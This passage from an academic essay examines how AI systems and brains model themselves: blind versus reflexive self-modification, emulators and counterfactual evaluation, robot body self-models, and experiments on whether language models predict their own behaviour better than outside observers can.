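where a mechanism *M* turns an old rule *R* into a new rule *R*′, given a criterion *N* for judging changes and the state of the world *W*. The change is reflexive if a representation of the rule, of the mechanism or of the relation between them helps to cause it. If the change happens without any such representation, it is blind.

Koch's main example of blind change is gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's parameters *θ*, the numbers that determine its outputs, by the rule

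*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

where *L* is the loss, a measure of the network's error, ∇*L* is the slope of the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network with one parameter multiplies its input by *θ*, and that *θ* is 2. For an input of 2 it gives 4, but the correct answer is 6. With the squared error as the loss, the slope is −8. If *η* is 0.05, the parameter rises to 2.4 and the output to 4.8.

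The network has improved, and the loss measured its performance, but the optimiser, the program that makes the adjustment, uses the slope only to set the direction and size of the step. Nothing in the calculation represents the network's rule, the method of adjustment or that an adjustment is taking place. Koch adds that this counts as blind self-modification only if one treats the optimiser as part of the system.

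A blind change can go deep, and a reflexive change can be shallow. Koch distinguishes changes to a local rule, changes to the rules or mechanisms that control it, and changes to the criterion that judges the results. Variations on the software agent illustrate each combination:

| What changes | Blind change | Reflexive change |
|---|---|---|
| A local rule | A failure lowers the value of attempting "database" tasks | The agent stops using a tool because its self-model predicts that it will misuse the tool |
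| The learning mechanism | The step size shrinks automatically after every update | The agent increases the step size because its records show that its estimates lag behind its performance |
| The criterion | A copying error changes how the agent weighs speed against accuracy | The agent revises those weights because it represents its present standard as favouring careless work |

Koch knows of no uncontroversial case where a current artificial system revises its own criterion. A system can use a self-model without modifying itself, for example when an agent checks its success rate and then asks for help.

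Koch proposes looking at what carries over to other tasks to find out which kind of change has occurred. If only the value for "database" tasks has changed, the agent will learn about a new label as it did before, but if its step size has changed, it will learn about every new label at a different speed.

To find out whether the change was reflexive, a researcher must measure three properties separately: what the system represents about its own functioning, what it can modify, and whether the representation helps cause the modification. A system can have one of these properties without another. Gradient descent modifies parameters without representing them, and a person can learn about a feature of their own brain from a scan but have no way to alter it directly. Koch also warns against treating a verbal report as proof of the causal link, and cites experiments in which people explained choices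 they had not made. Reading information from a network's internal activity doesn't prove the link either, because the network may not use that information.

Barkan and colleagues have evidence on the first two properties and some on the third. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had made so far. For each group, they found the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined, and these cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions. But the models stated their confidence and their decision in the same reply, so the stated confidence may have guided the decision, or both may have come from some earlier step.

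The results for Claude Sonnet 3.5 fit both explanations. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, although its stated confidence had fallen much less. Many of its estimates may have been just above the cut-off, so a small drop changed its decisions. Or its losses may have directly made it more cautious, as they do with Agent A, and lowered its stated confidence as a side effect. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to change only the estimate.

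## Can the system evaluate actions and conditions it has not experienced?

Changing only an agent's self-estimate is hard if nobody knows where it is stored. It is easier to change the agent's situation, for example by telling it that failure will now carry a larger penalty. If the agent changes its behaviour before it has failed under the new terms, feedback can't explain the change. The test of counterfactual use relies on this inference. A system passes if it uses its self-model to evaluate something that isn't happening, such as a movement it has never made or a job it would have to do without one of its tools.

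### How an emulator works

Research on movement offers a detailed account of how a system could evaluate actions and conditions it has not experienced. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, argues that the brain contains emulators, circuits that mimic how the body responds to commands. Engineers call such a device a forward model because it works from cause to effect, from a command to its result.

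Emulators would solve a timing problem. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, reports that signals about the arm's position take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect a movement. Yet within the first 70 milliseconds of a reach, people make corrections that seem to depend on such signals. On Grush's account, the motor centres send a command to the muscles and a copy, the efference copy, to the emulator. The emulator predicts the sensory feedback, so the controller can start correcting the movement before the real feedback arrives. Some chemical plants use the same method because real feedback arrives too late to adjust the reaction.

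An emulator would gradually drift away from the real body if nothing corrected it. Grush therefore builds it into a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for combining a prediction with an unreliable measurement. In the simplest case, where the senses measure position directly, the filter works in two steps:

prediction = *V* × (previous estimate) + *e*

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

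Here *V* describes how the position would change without a command, and *e* is the expected effect of the command. The gain *K*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the measurement corrects the prediction. Suppose your hand is 10 cm from your body and would stay there without a command (*V* = 1), and your brain sends a command to move it 5 cm further. The prediction is 15 cm. If your senses then measure 17 cm and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 15.5 cm. *K* should be higher when the senses are reliable and the body is unpredictable. When *K* is 1, the estimate equals the measurement, and the system works by ordinary feedback.

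To run the emulator offline, the brain has to set *K* to 0, so that the senses no longer correct the prediction, and stop the command from reaching the muscles. The emulator then produces the sensations that the movement would have caused, so the controller can try out a reach while the arm stays still.

Grush thinks this is what happens when people imagine moving. On a rival theory, imagining a movement is just activity in the motor centres, with no emulator. Grush compares this to a pilot who moves the controls with neither an aircraft nor a flight simulator attached. The pilot's hand movements aren't instrument readings, and something has to convert the movements into readings. Grush also uses emulators to explain why some amputees can move their phantom limb at will and others can't. Those who can't were often paralysed in that limb before the amputation, so their emulators may have learned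 that no command moves it.

The evidence for the online part of the theory is more direct. In an experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, people moved a hand without seeing it and then estimated its position. They overestimated how far it had moved, and the error grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second, then shrank. A Kalman filter would produce this pattern, because it relies on an uncorrected prediction until sensory feedback arrives. But the experiment doesn't show that people can run the same circuit offline.

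An emulator of one's own arm is a self-model, because the arm is part of the system. An emulator of a chemical reactor works the same way but models something else. How well either can predict the results of untried actions depends on its design. Grush allows that an emulator might just look up the closest match in a large table of past commands and their results. An "articulated" emulator has a separate component for each important variable, such as elbow angle, and these components interact as the real variables do. It could work out the result of an unfamiliar combination of commands, whereas the table could only return the result of a past command.

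### Does representation begin when a model can run offline?

In 1999, Andy Clark and Rick Grush proposed that a system uses robust internal representations only if it can decouple them from what they represent. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides on the proposal, treats the emulator for reaching as a minimal example. The emulator first makes real movements smoother and can then support planning without any movement.

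Clark had already distinguished weak and strong ways for an inner state to stand in for something. A weak stand-in carries information about a thing and helps control behaviour. For example, some cells in a rat's brain track the direction of its head, and the rat uses them to run mazes. A strong stand-in can also guide appropriate behaviour when the thing is absent or doesn't exist. Clark argues that we posit internal representations largely to explain abilities like planning next year's holiday, which can't affect us yet. The centrifugal governor never needs a strong stand-in, because the engine's speed acts on it continuously.

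According to the lecture slides *Representation*, Grush calls a state that merely carries information a "presentation" and reserves "representation" for a model used offline to try out actions, much as a chess player might try out moves on a second board. The slides also describe Murphy, a robot that learned a model of its mechanical arm by watching the results of its own movements. Murphy could then use the model instead of feedback to work out how to reach a target past other objects.

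One objection is that full decoupling is too strict a requirement. *Computational Thinkers* considers a forward model that always runs just ahead of action and can never run alone. During a reach, such a model stands in for feedback that doesn't exist yet, so it seems odd to say that it represents nothing. According to the slides, it might still count as a representation, but only if someone can show that it stands in for the feedback and doesn't merely carry information about it.

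This objection weakens decoupling as a definition of representation more than it weakens the test. A forward model that only predicts the result of the current command may well be an internal model, but the system isn't using it to evaluate alternatives. A system that fails the test of counterfactual use may therefore still have a self-model.

Others object that offline thought is rare and most intelligent behaviour consists of rapid exchanges with the environment. Clark agrees that such exchanges evolved first, but replies that offline thought may reuse the circuits that control them. Clark cites findings that mental rehearsal improves sports skills and that the cerebellum, usually regarded as a motor area, is active during mental imagery.

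### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether an animal is predicting the result of its action (model-based choice) or repeating actions that were rewarded (model-free choice). *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that model-free methods usually reach a good policy, but they need a lot of experience and have to relearn when the environment starts to work differently. A model-based agent can use what it knows about the change to predict new outcomes.

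*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the classic devaluation experiment. Rodents learn to press a lever for food, with either moderate or extensive training. The experimenters then put half the animals off that food, either by letting them eat their fill or by teaching them an aversion to it. The other animals go through the same procedure with a different food. Finally, all the animals can press the lever again, but the experimenters withhold the food, because an animal that received it could learn from feedback that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

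When animals trained to press a lever for food no longer want the food, they press less if their training was moderate but keep pressing if it was extensive. The usual explanation is that moderately trained animals predict the food and respond to its current value, while extensively trained animals have formed a habit that doesn't depend on the outcome.

Later work has tied the test more closely to model-based learning. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse in two sessions, one after it had 45 minutes to drink the flavour it had earned in training and one after it drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports two experiments in which people whose choices during training showed fewer signs of model-based learning were more likely to keep responding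 for an outcome that had lost its value.

But an agent can pass the devaluation test without a self-model. A rat that stops pressing must have some information about what the lever delivers, but it may have none about how reliably it presses levers. To test for a self-model, we need a change whose consequences depend on the agent's own reliability.

### A new penalty and a missing tool

Agents A, B and C provide two such changes. They each succeed at 70% of "database" tasks, and asking for help is worth 2 points. Suppose the operator announces that a failure will now cost 30 points instead of 10. Attempting a task is then worth

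10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

points on average, which exceeds 2 only if *p* is greater than 0.8. At a success rate of 0.7, an attempt loses 2 points on average, so all three agents should start asking for help.

Agents B and C stop attempting the tasks immediately, because each compares its estimate of 0.7 with the new threshold of 0.8. Agent B can do this only if it calculates the threshold from the payoffs. If an engineer has fixed the threshold at 0.6, Agent B will keep attempting the tasks.

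Agent A can't use the announcement, because its stored value of 4 combines its success rate and the old payoffs in a single number that it can't separate. It has to learn from new results. If each result equalled the new average of −2, a step size of 0.1 would lower the value from 4 to 3.4, 2.86, 2.37 and then 1.94, so Agent A would start asking for help after four attempts. Real results vary, and a failure on the first attempt would lower the value to 0.6. But successes only raise the value, so Agent A can't switch until it has lost 30 points at least once.

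A quick response to a new payoff is evidence of counterfactual use only if the payoff affects something the agent has already included in a stored value. For example, a new payment for asking for help wouldn't distinguish the agents, since Agent A already responds to such offers at once.

Agent B's method resembles the successor representation, which computer scientists place between model-free and model-based choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that such an agent stores how much time it expects to spend in each future state, counting distant visits for less. It then multiplies these figures by the rewards:

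*V*(*x*) = Σ *M*(*x*, *y*) *r*(*y*)

*M*(*x*, *y*) is the expected time an agent spends in state *y* after starting in state *x*, and *r*(*y*) is the reward in *y*. If we treat success and failure as Agent B's two future states, the value of attempting changes from 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = −2. *Reward Bases* notes that an agent that has stored *M* can recalculate its values as soon as the rewards change.

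Suppose that failure costs 10 points again, but the operator removes the migration tool and tells the agents. Their true success rate drops to 40%. Agent C had estimated its success rate by multiplying its chance of writing a correct query, 0.875, by the tool's reliability, 0.8. If its model also implies that it can do the migration by hand with probability 0.46, it can replace 0.8 with 0.46 and get a new estimate of about 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.6, so it asks for help before it has failed once without the tool.

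Agent B has only its old rate for "database" tasks and no record of what that rate depends on. With average results, the rate falls from 0.7 to 0.67, 0.643, 0.619 and then 0.597, so Agent B, like Agent A, switches after four attempts.

| Change | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 30 points | After about four attempts | At once | At once |
| Operator removes the tool | After about four attempts | After about four attempts | At once |

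Agent C's advantage depends on having the right model. It needs to represent that database tasks use the tool and to estimate reasonably well its chance of succeeding by hand. If it put that chance at 0.8, it would carry on as before and fail more often than it expected.

Experiments on people have tested the same two kinds of change. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, before choosing between the two starting points. A system that uses a successor representation can adjust to swapped rewards, but when the third stimuli are swapped, its stored predictions of what follows each starting point are wrong. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*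 notes that experiments have found this difficulty in people too.

### Robots that model their own bodies

Robots provide some of the clearest physical examples of a system using a self-model to evaluate actions it has not tried, because engineers can inspect the model and watch the robot use it. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints that had to work out the shape of its body. After each movement, the robot used readings from its tilt sensors to build 15 candidate models of how its parts might fit together. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and performed it. After 16 movements, it used the best model to test ways of walking in simulation.

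The robot's self-model was good enough to find usable gaits. The researchers ran 30 simulated gaits on the real robot, which generally moved forward, though often not as far as the model predicted. Thirty random behaviours did not generally move it forward. After the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter and found a new way to walk.

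Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two others that chose the test movements at random. With this method, the robot found the correct body plan in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the others. After the damage, its estimate of the broken leg's length was off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm. Because all three methods built self-models, the comparison shows that a robot learns about its body faster by choosing informative movements, but not how a robot without a self-model would have done.

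*On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared learning to walk with and without a self-model. The researchers trained a self-model of each of six simulated robots on data from the robot's random movements. A learning program then practised walking entirely inside the self-model. The researchers also trained the same kind of program directly on an equal amount of data, without a self-model. With 1,000 data points, the advantage of the self-model grew with the robot's number of degrees of freedom, meaning the independent ways it could move. This number accounted for 90% of the variation in the advantage (*R*² = 0.90).

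Six robots are a small sample, and they differed in more than their number of joints. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried a real robot with 12 motors and report an improvement of 3,000%. That percentage is hard to interpret because the robot trained without a self-model never managed to walk forward, so even modest progress would produce a very large percentage. But the experiment shows that practice inside a self-model can replace a lot of physical practice. The researchers were also able to train a simulated robot to jump using its existing self-model, without collecting new data.

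Watching a robot recover from damage is not enough to show that it has a self-model, because a robot can also recover without one. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) divides most research on damaged robots into self-modelling and "control-adaptation", in which a robot finds a new policy without first modelling its body. Control-adaptation can work very well on a well-defined task.

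Avtges and colleagues' own robot is a soft wrist that has a self-model but uses it differently from the walking robots. The researchers trained a network to predict forces on the wrist's flexible actuators from their shape and a compressed description of their damage. After a new cut or burn, the wrist compares several of these predictions with a few seconds of measurements and finds the weighted combination that fits best, which reduced its prediction error by 90%. It then uses the model to estimate the current forces on it, much like the forward model that never runs offline. The wrist adapts through a self-model, but estimating a present force is not a counterfactual use of that model.

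More recent robots can learn a body model from video and use it to plan. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, filmed a robot arm with one camera as it moved through its range of positions. A network learned from 10,000 frames to predict which points in space the arm would occupy for any set of joint angles. The robot could then search for angles that would put its tip in a chosen place, or for a path around obstacles at known positions. When the researchers replaced one link with a bent one, the camera image no longer matched the prediction, which revealed the damage. But the robot needed new images and further training to predict its new shape accurately.

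*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a humanoid robot that first had to learn which of two bodies in view was its own. The robot matched its joint readings to the images and identified its own body correctly more than 99.5% of the time. It then learned a three-dimensional model of that body. Planning with the model brought its hand within 10 cm of a target in 44 of 50 trials. In a harder task, where the arm had to pass through a round hole in a board, 10 of 14 planned paths reached the target.

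The first step was critical. When the researchers deliberately gave the robot the wrong body 50% of the time, the overlap between its predicted and actual shape fell from 0.90 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model covers only geometry. It can predict where a leg would be but not whether the robot would fall over, so the researchers had to hold the robot up while it copied whole-body poses.

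A self-model may also be less accurate than it appears. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images made existing systems worse at predicting body shape and planning, though cleaning up the images restored most of the performance. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can fit images well and still be wrong about how the joints move. Their model represents the axis of each joint explicitly, so it can calculate positions outside the range of movements used to build it. On a real six-jointed arm, its median error in predicting where the tip would be was 6.4 mm. The standard model, even after calibration, had a median error of 11.7 mm.

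A general-purpose AI model can also use a body model that it didn't learn itself. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) connected a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, to a robot arm. To write with a pen, the AI model must position the pen's tip, but its commands move the gripper. It can query a separate body model to convert one position into the other, or to check whether the whole arm could follow a proposed path. The body model returns "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to answer.

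In 32 trials on four tasks, including pouring and writing, the AI model completed 75% of the tasks with this system and 25% with a standard one. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the gain came from the surrounding software. That software also kept structured records of past actions, so the body model may not explain the whole gain.

### Adapting to another world and considering it

A system can behave differently in different worlds without considering any world other than its own. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

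The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. The mouse counts as an agent if it would switch once it knew about the change.

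But the mouse may become aware of the change through repeated trials. Agent A would then also qualify, since it stops attempting tasks after enough penalised failures. An investigator can see that it adapts by comparing its behaviour under the two penalties, but Agent A never makes that comparison. Kenton and colleagues' definition therefore includes reactive systems that adapt, while the test of counterfactual use requires the system to evaluate the alternative before experiencing it.

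*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that adapting to enough different environments reveals information about their causes. Its theorem assumes that we know the best policy for every version of an environment produced by altering individual variables, including random mixtures of these alterations. An investigator can almost always reconstruct the causes that affect the agent's goal by varying the odds in a mixture and finding where the best decision changes. But the investigator does this reconstruction. As with Richens and colleagues' theorem, the system itself might only look up its choices in a table.

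The answer can also depend on what one counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat counts as an agent only if one includes the process that created it. The same applies to most policies that a computer learns from reward and then stops updating.

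Kwiatkowski and colleagues' walking robot is a difficult case for the test of counterfactual use, because its training used a self-model counterfactually but its finished walking controller doesn't. The learning program used the self-model to try out movements the robot had never made. This produced a small network that turns the robot's current state into motor commands without trying out alternatives.

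## Can the system predict itself better than an observer can?

A robot with a model of its body can predict where its arm will end up before it moves. An agent with a model of its own abilities should likewise be able to predict what it will do, or whether it will succeed. But an accurate prediction is weak evidence of a self-model, because an observer might have made the same prediction from the agent's records.

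Suppose an observer has a log of Agent B's results on "database" tasks and knows how the agent learns. The observer can apply the same updates to calculate the agent's estimate at every moment and predict when it will start asking for help. The same method works for Agent A's stored value, so neither agent could predict itself better than this observer can.

Agent C can predict its own performance better than an observer can when the operator removes its migration tool. It predicts that its success rate will drop from 70% to 40%, while an observer whose log shows only the 70% would not. Agent C has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same inputs and records lacks. If the log also listed every migration Agent C had done by hand, the observer could work out the 40% too, and Agent C would no longer have privileged access.

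The relevant measure is therefore the system's advantage, which is the accuracy of its forecasts about itself minus the accuracy of an equally informed observer's forecasts about it. The advantage can be zero even if the system forecasts itself perfectly, and large even if it is often wrong. A system with a self-model can also have no advantage, as with Agent B, so a system that fails this test isn't necessarily reactive. Much of the dispute about language models is over what an observer must have to count as "equally informed".

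### An observer trained on the same behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the observer many records. They asked language models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of what it would write to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". Other questions were whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether its advice would favour wealth. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

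Before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts it had not trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To create an observer, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

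Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. A difference in general ability can't explain why each model did better on its own behaviour. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

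Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its forecasts would change to match. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

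The advantage did not hold on every task. No model beat the common-answer baseline when predicting a feature of a long text it would write, such as the sentiment of a film review. The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?". On that task, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

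### Access or resemblance

If GPT-4o predicts Llama's output partly by working out what GPT-4o would write, it will go wrong wherever the two models differ, whereas Llama can use the same method on itself without making those errors. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for this advantage. They propose a stricter standard, that a model should predict itself better than a very similar model can.

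They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no special training. Some of the models were near twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. The test used pairs of sentences that differ very little, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ is

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

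where *P* is the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Researchers can calculate this figure without asking the model anything. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. If a model has access to its own preferences, its answers should match its own ΔDirect more closely than they match a near twin's.

Song and colleagues found no such effect. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's answers correlated at most 0.25 with its own probabilities, and they matched those of a nearly identical model about equally well. Once the researchers accounted for similarity between models, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which had no correct answer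 that could make the models agree.

This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. A near twin is also an unusual observer, because it has almost the same machinery as the model as well as the same inputs. It may be able to predict the model for the same reason the model can predict itself. The model could therefore tie with a twin and still have privileged access as defined here, since an observer with only the records could do worse. The experiment found no link between one model's particular probabilities and its own answers about grammar.

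Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for an advantage in newer models without training them to predict themselves. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of one's own answer
- predicting what one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- identifying which of several similar prompts produced a text
- guessing a secret word from clues that the same model had written.

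On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (*p* = 0.021), which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on special training. But the observers had no examples of the behaviour they were predicting, so they knew less than the observers in Binder and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also chose tasks on which models tend to give different answers. Under these conditions, a model that assumed all other models answer as it does would be best at predicting itself.

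### Reading the answer off a simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeeded by simulating themselves. In their account, a model asked for the second character of its output would internally complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and then read off the "u".

A system may not need a self-model to predict itself better than an observer can. A calculator could "predict" whether its answer to 9 × 4 would be even by computing 36 and checking the last digit. Its prediction would always match its answer, though it contains no description of how it calculates or how reliable it is.

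Several of the results fit this explanation. A film review is probably too long for a model to compose internally before it answers. Simulation would also explain why the forecasts followed GPT-4o's changed behaviour, since a stored description of its old habits would have gone out of date.

The models' probabilities are further evidence that a model can predict itself better than an observer can. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. An ideal forecast of the second character would then give "a" a 70% chance and "e" a 30% chance. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the observer's error was 21.3 points. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama must have got the probabilities of the other answers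 from somewhere else.

The best reply to the objection is that a simulation still uses privileged information. GPT-4o saw thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour but could not reproduce it. Llama could draw on its own parameters, which determine its behaviour in cases the examples don't cover.

A system can have privileged access without having a self-model. Programs in 3-LISP had a description of themselves that could not go out of date, because it was also what ran them. A model that simulates its answer is in a similar position, because it runs the process whose result it is predicting. Grush's emulator, by contrast, is a separate circuit that stands in for the body. Success on these tasks therefore shows that a model can use information about what it would do, but not that it represents what it is generally like.

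Forbidding written reasoning doesn't rule out simulation, since a network can complete a phrase internally before it writes anything. Naphade and colleagues forbade written reasoning, and they also ran a training experiment whose result has an even simpler explanation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond to certain prompts with randomly assigned words. Afterwards, it could name the assigned word when asked what its first word would be. But they had restricted its replies to the 50 words in use, so it may have just given its trained response to a familiar prompt.

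Simulation is less likely to explain an experiment discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). Researchers trained two models to make choices using random weights for the options' attributes. The models then reported how much weight they gave each attribute, and their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Ordinary models could not guess these weights. Simulating a single choice wouldn't reveal a weight, so the models seem to have had more general information about themselves. But they may have learned this information as a fact during training and later recalled it. An observer who saw enough of the choices could also have estimated the weights, so the experiment is better evidence of a self-model than of privileged access.

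### Thin and thick introspection

Whether any of these abilities count as introspection depends on the definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a minimal definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states or mechanisms and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the description.

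Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words and that the model cannot read directly. When they set it low and asked Google's Gemini to estimate it, Gemini correctly inferred a low temperature from how consistent and focused its responses had been. This counts as introspection on their definition because the setting affected the report through the text. They reject another case, in which Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described reading it aloud several times. Gemini could not have done this, and was probably imitating how people describe their writing.

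Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a causal link between a state and a report of it isn't enough for introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. If the person then correctly says that they have a fever, their state has caused their report, but they haven't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore propose a thick definition, on which introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation.

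Another experiment tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote "factual", "crazy" or plain sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

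The first result is strong evidence that the models were judging the style of the text. The second is weaker evidence because neither the models nor their observers did better than chance. Temperature is also a poor test of privileged access because a model has no direct access to the setting, as Comșa and Shanahan note.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, offer a definition of strict privileged access that leaves out computational cost. An observer who has only the model's input and output texts must be unable to recover the information reliably, while the model can use it because its internal states encode it. The three definitions treat the cases differently:

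| Definition | Judging temperature from one's own text | Simulating a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thin: an accurate report with a causal link | Counts | Counts |
| Strict: hidden from an observer with only the texts | Doesn't count | Counts if the texts don't reveal the answer |
| Thick: more reliable than any equally cheap outside method | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if an outsider can run the model as cheaply |

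The last cell poses a problem for Binder and colleagues' tasks. An outsider who wants to know the second character of Llama's answer can run Llama on the prompt and read the character. This takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it, and it is more reliable. Song and colleagues still cite Binder and colleagues' work as evidence of privileged access, so they may not have had this kind of outsider in mind.

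A forecast would meet the thick definition more clearly if it replaced a long computation. An experiment by Naphade and colleagues comes close to this. They had models reason through each of several ethical dilemmas ten times and averaged the resulting choices. They also asked the models for an immediate forecast of where the reasoning would lead and an immediate opinion on the dilemma. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate opinions were. But this comparison has no outside observer, and another model might also know how reasoning tends to change such opinions.

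### Explaining one's own decisions

A model can also help others predict it by explaining its decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two details, both with and without the explanation. The measure of an explanation's value is

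gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.3.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gains averaged 30% to 36% with a model's own explanation and 28% to 33% with the other model's. A model's own explanation gave the larger gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger.

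So most of an explanation's value didn't depend on which model wrote it. Some of the rest may come from the reasoning that many of the models wrote before answering, which the outsider wasn't given. The Gemma models, which don't reason in this way, had the smallest advantage. The resemblance objection also applies here, because every outsider came from a different model family, and a nearly identical model might have explained the decision just as well.

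Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a driverless car, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

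*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a comparison closer to Binder and colleagues' and found no advantage for self-prediction. The researchers collected odd behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour.

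Training made the models much better at predicting their own behaviour, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the conversation to go on. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Both models are small, and GPT-3.5, the weakest model in Binder and colleagues' experiment, had almost no advantage either. The task is also harder to simulate, because to know whether an edit matters, a model would have to work out its responses to two prompts, often at length, and compare them. The "Are you sure?" question has a similar structure, and the advantage disappeared there too.

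### One answer and a general tendency

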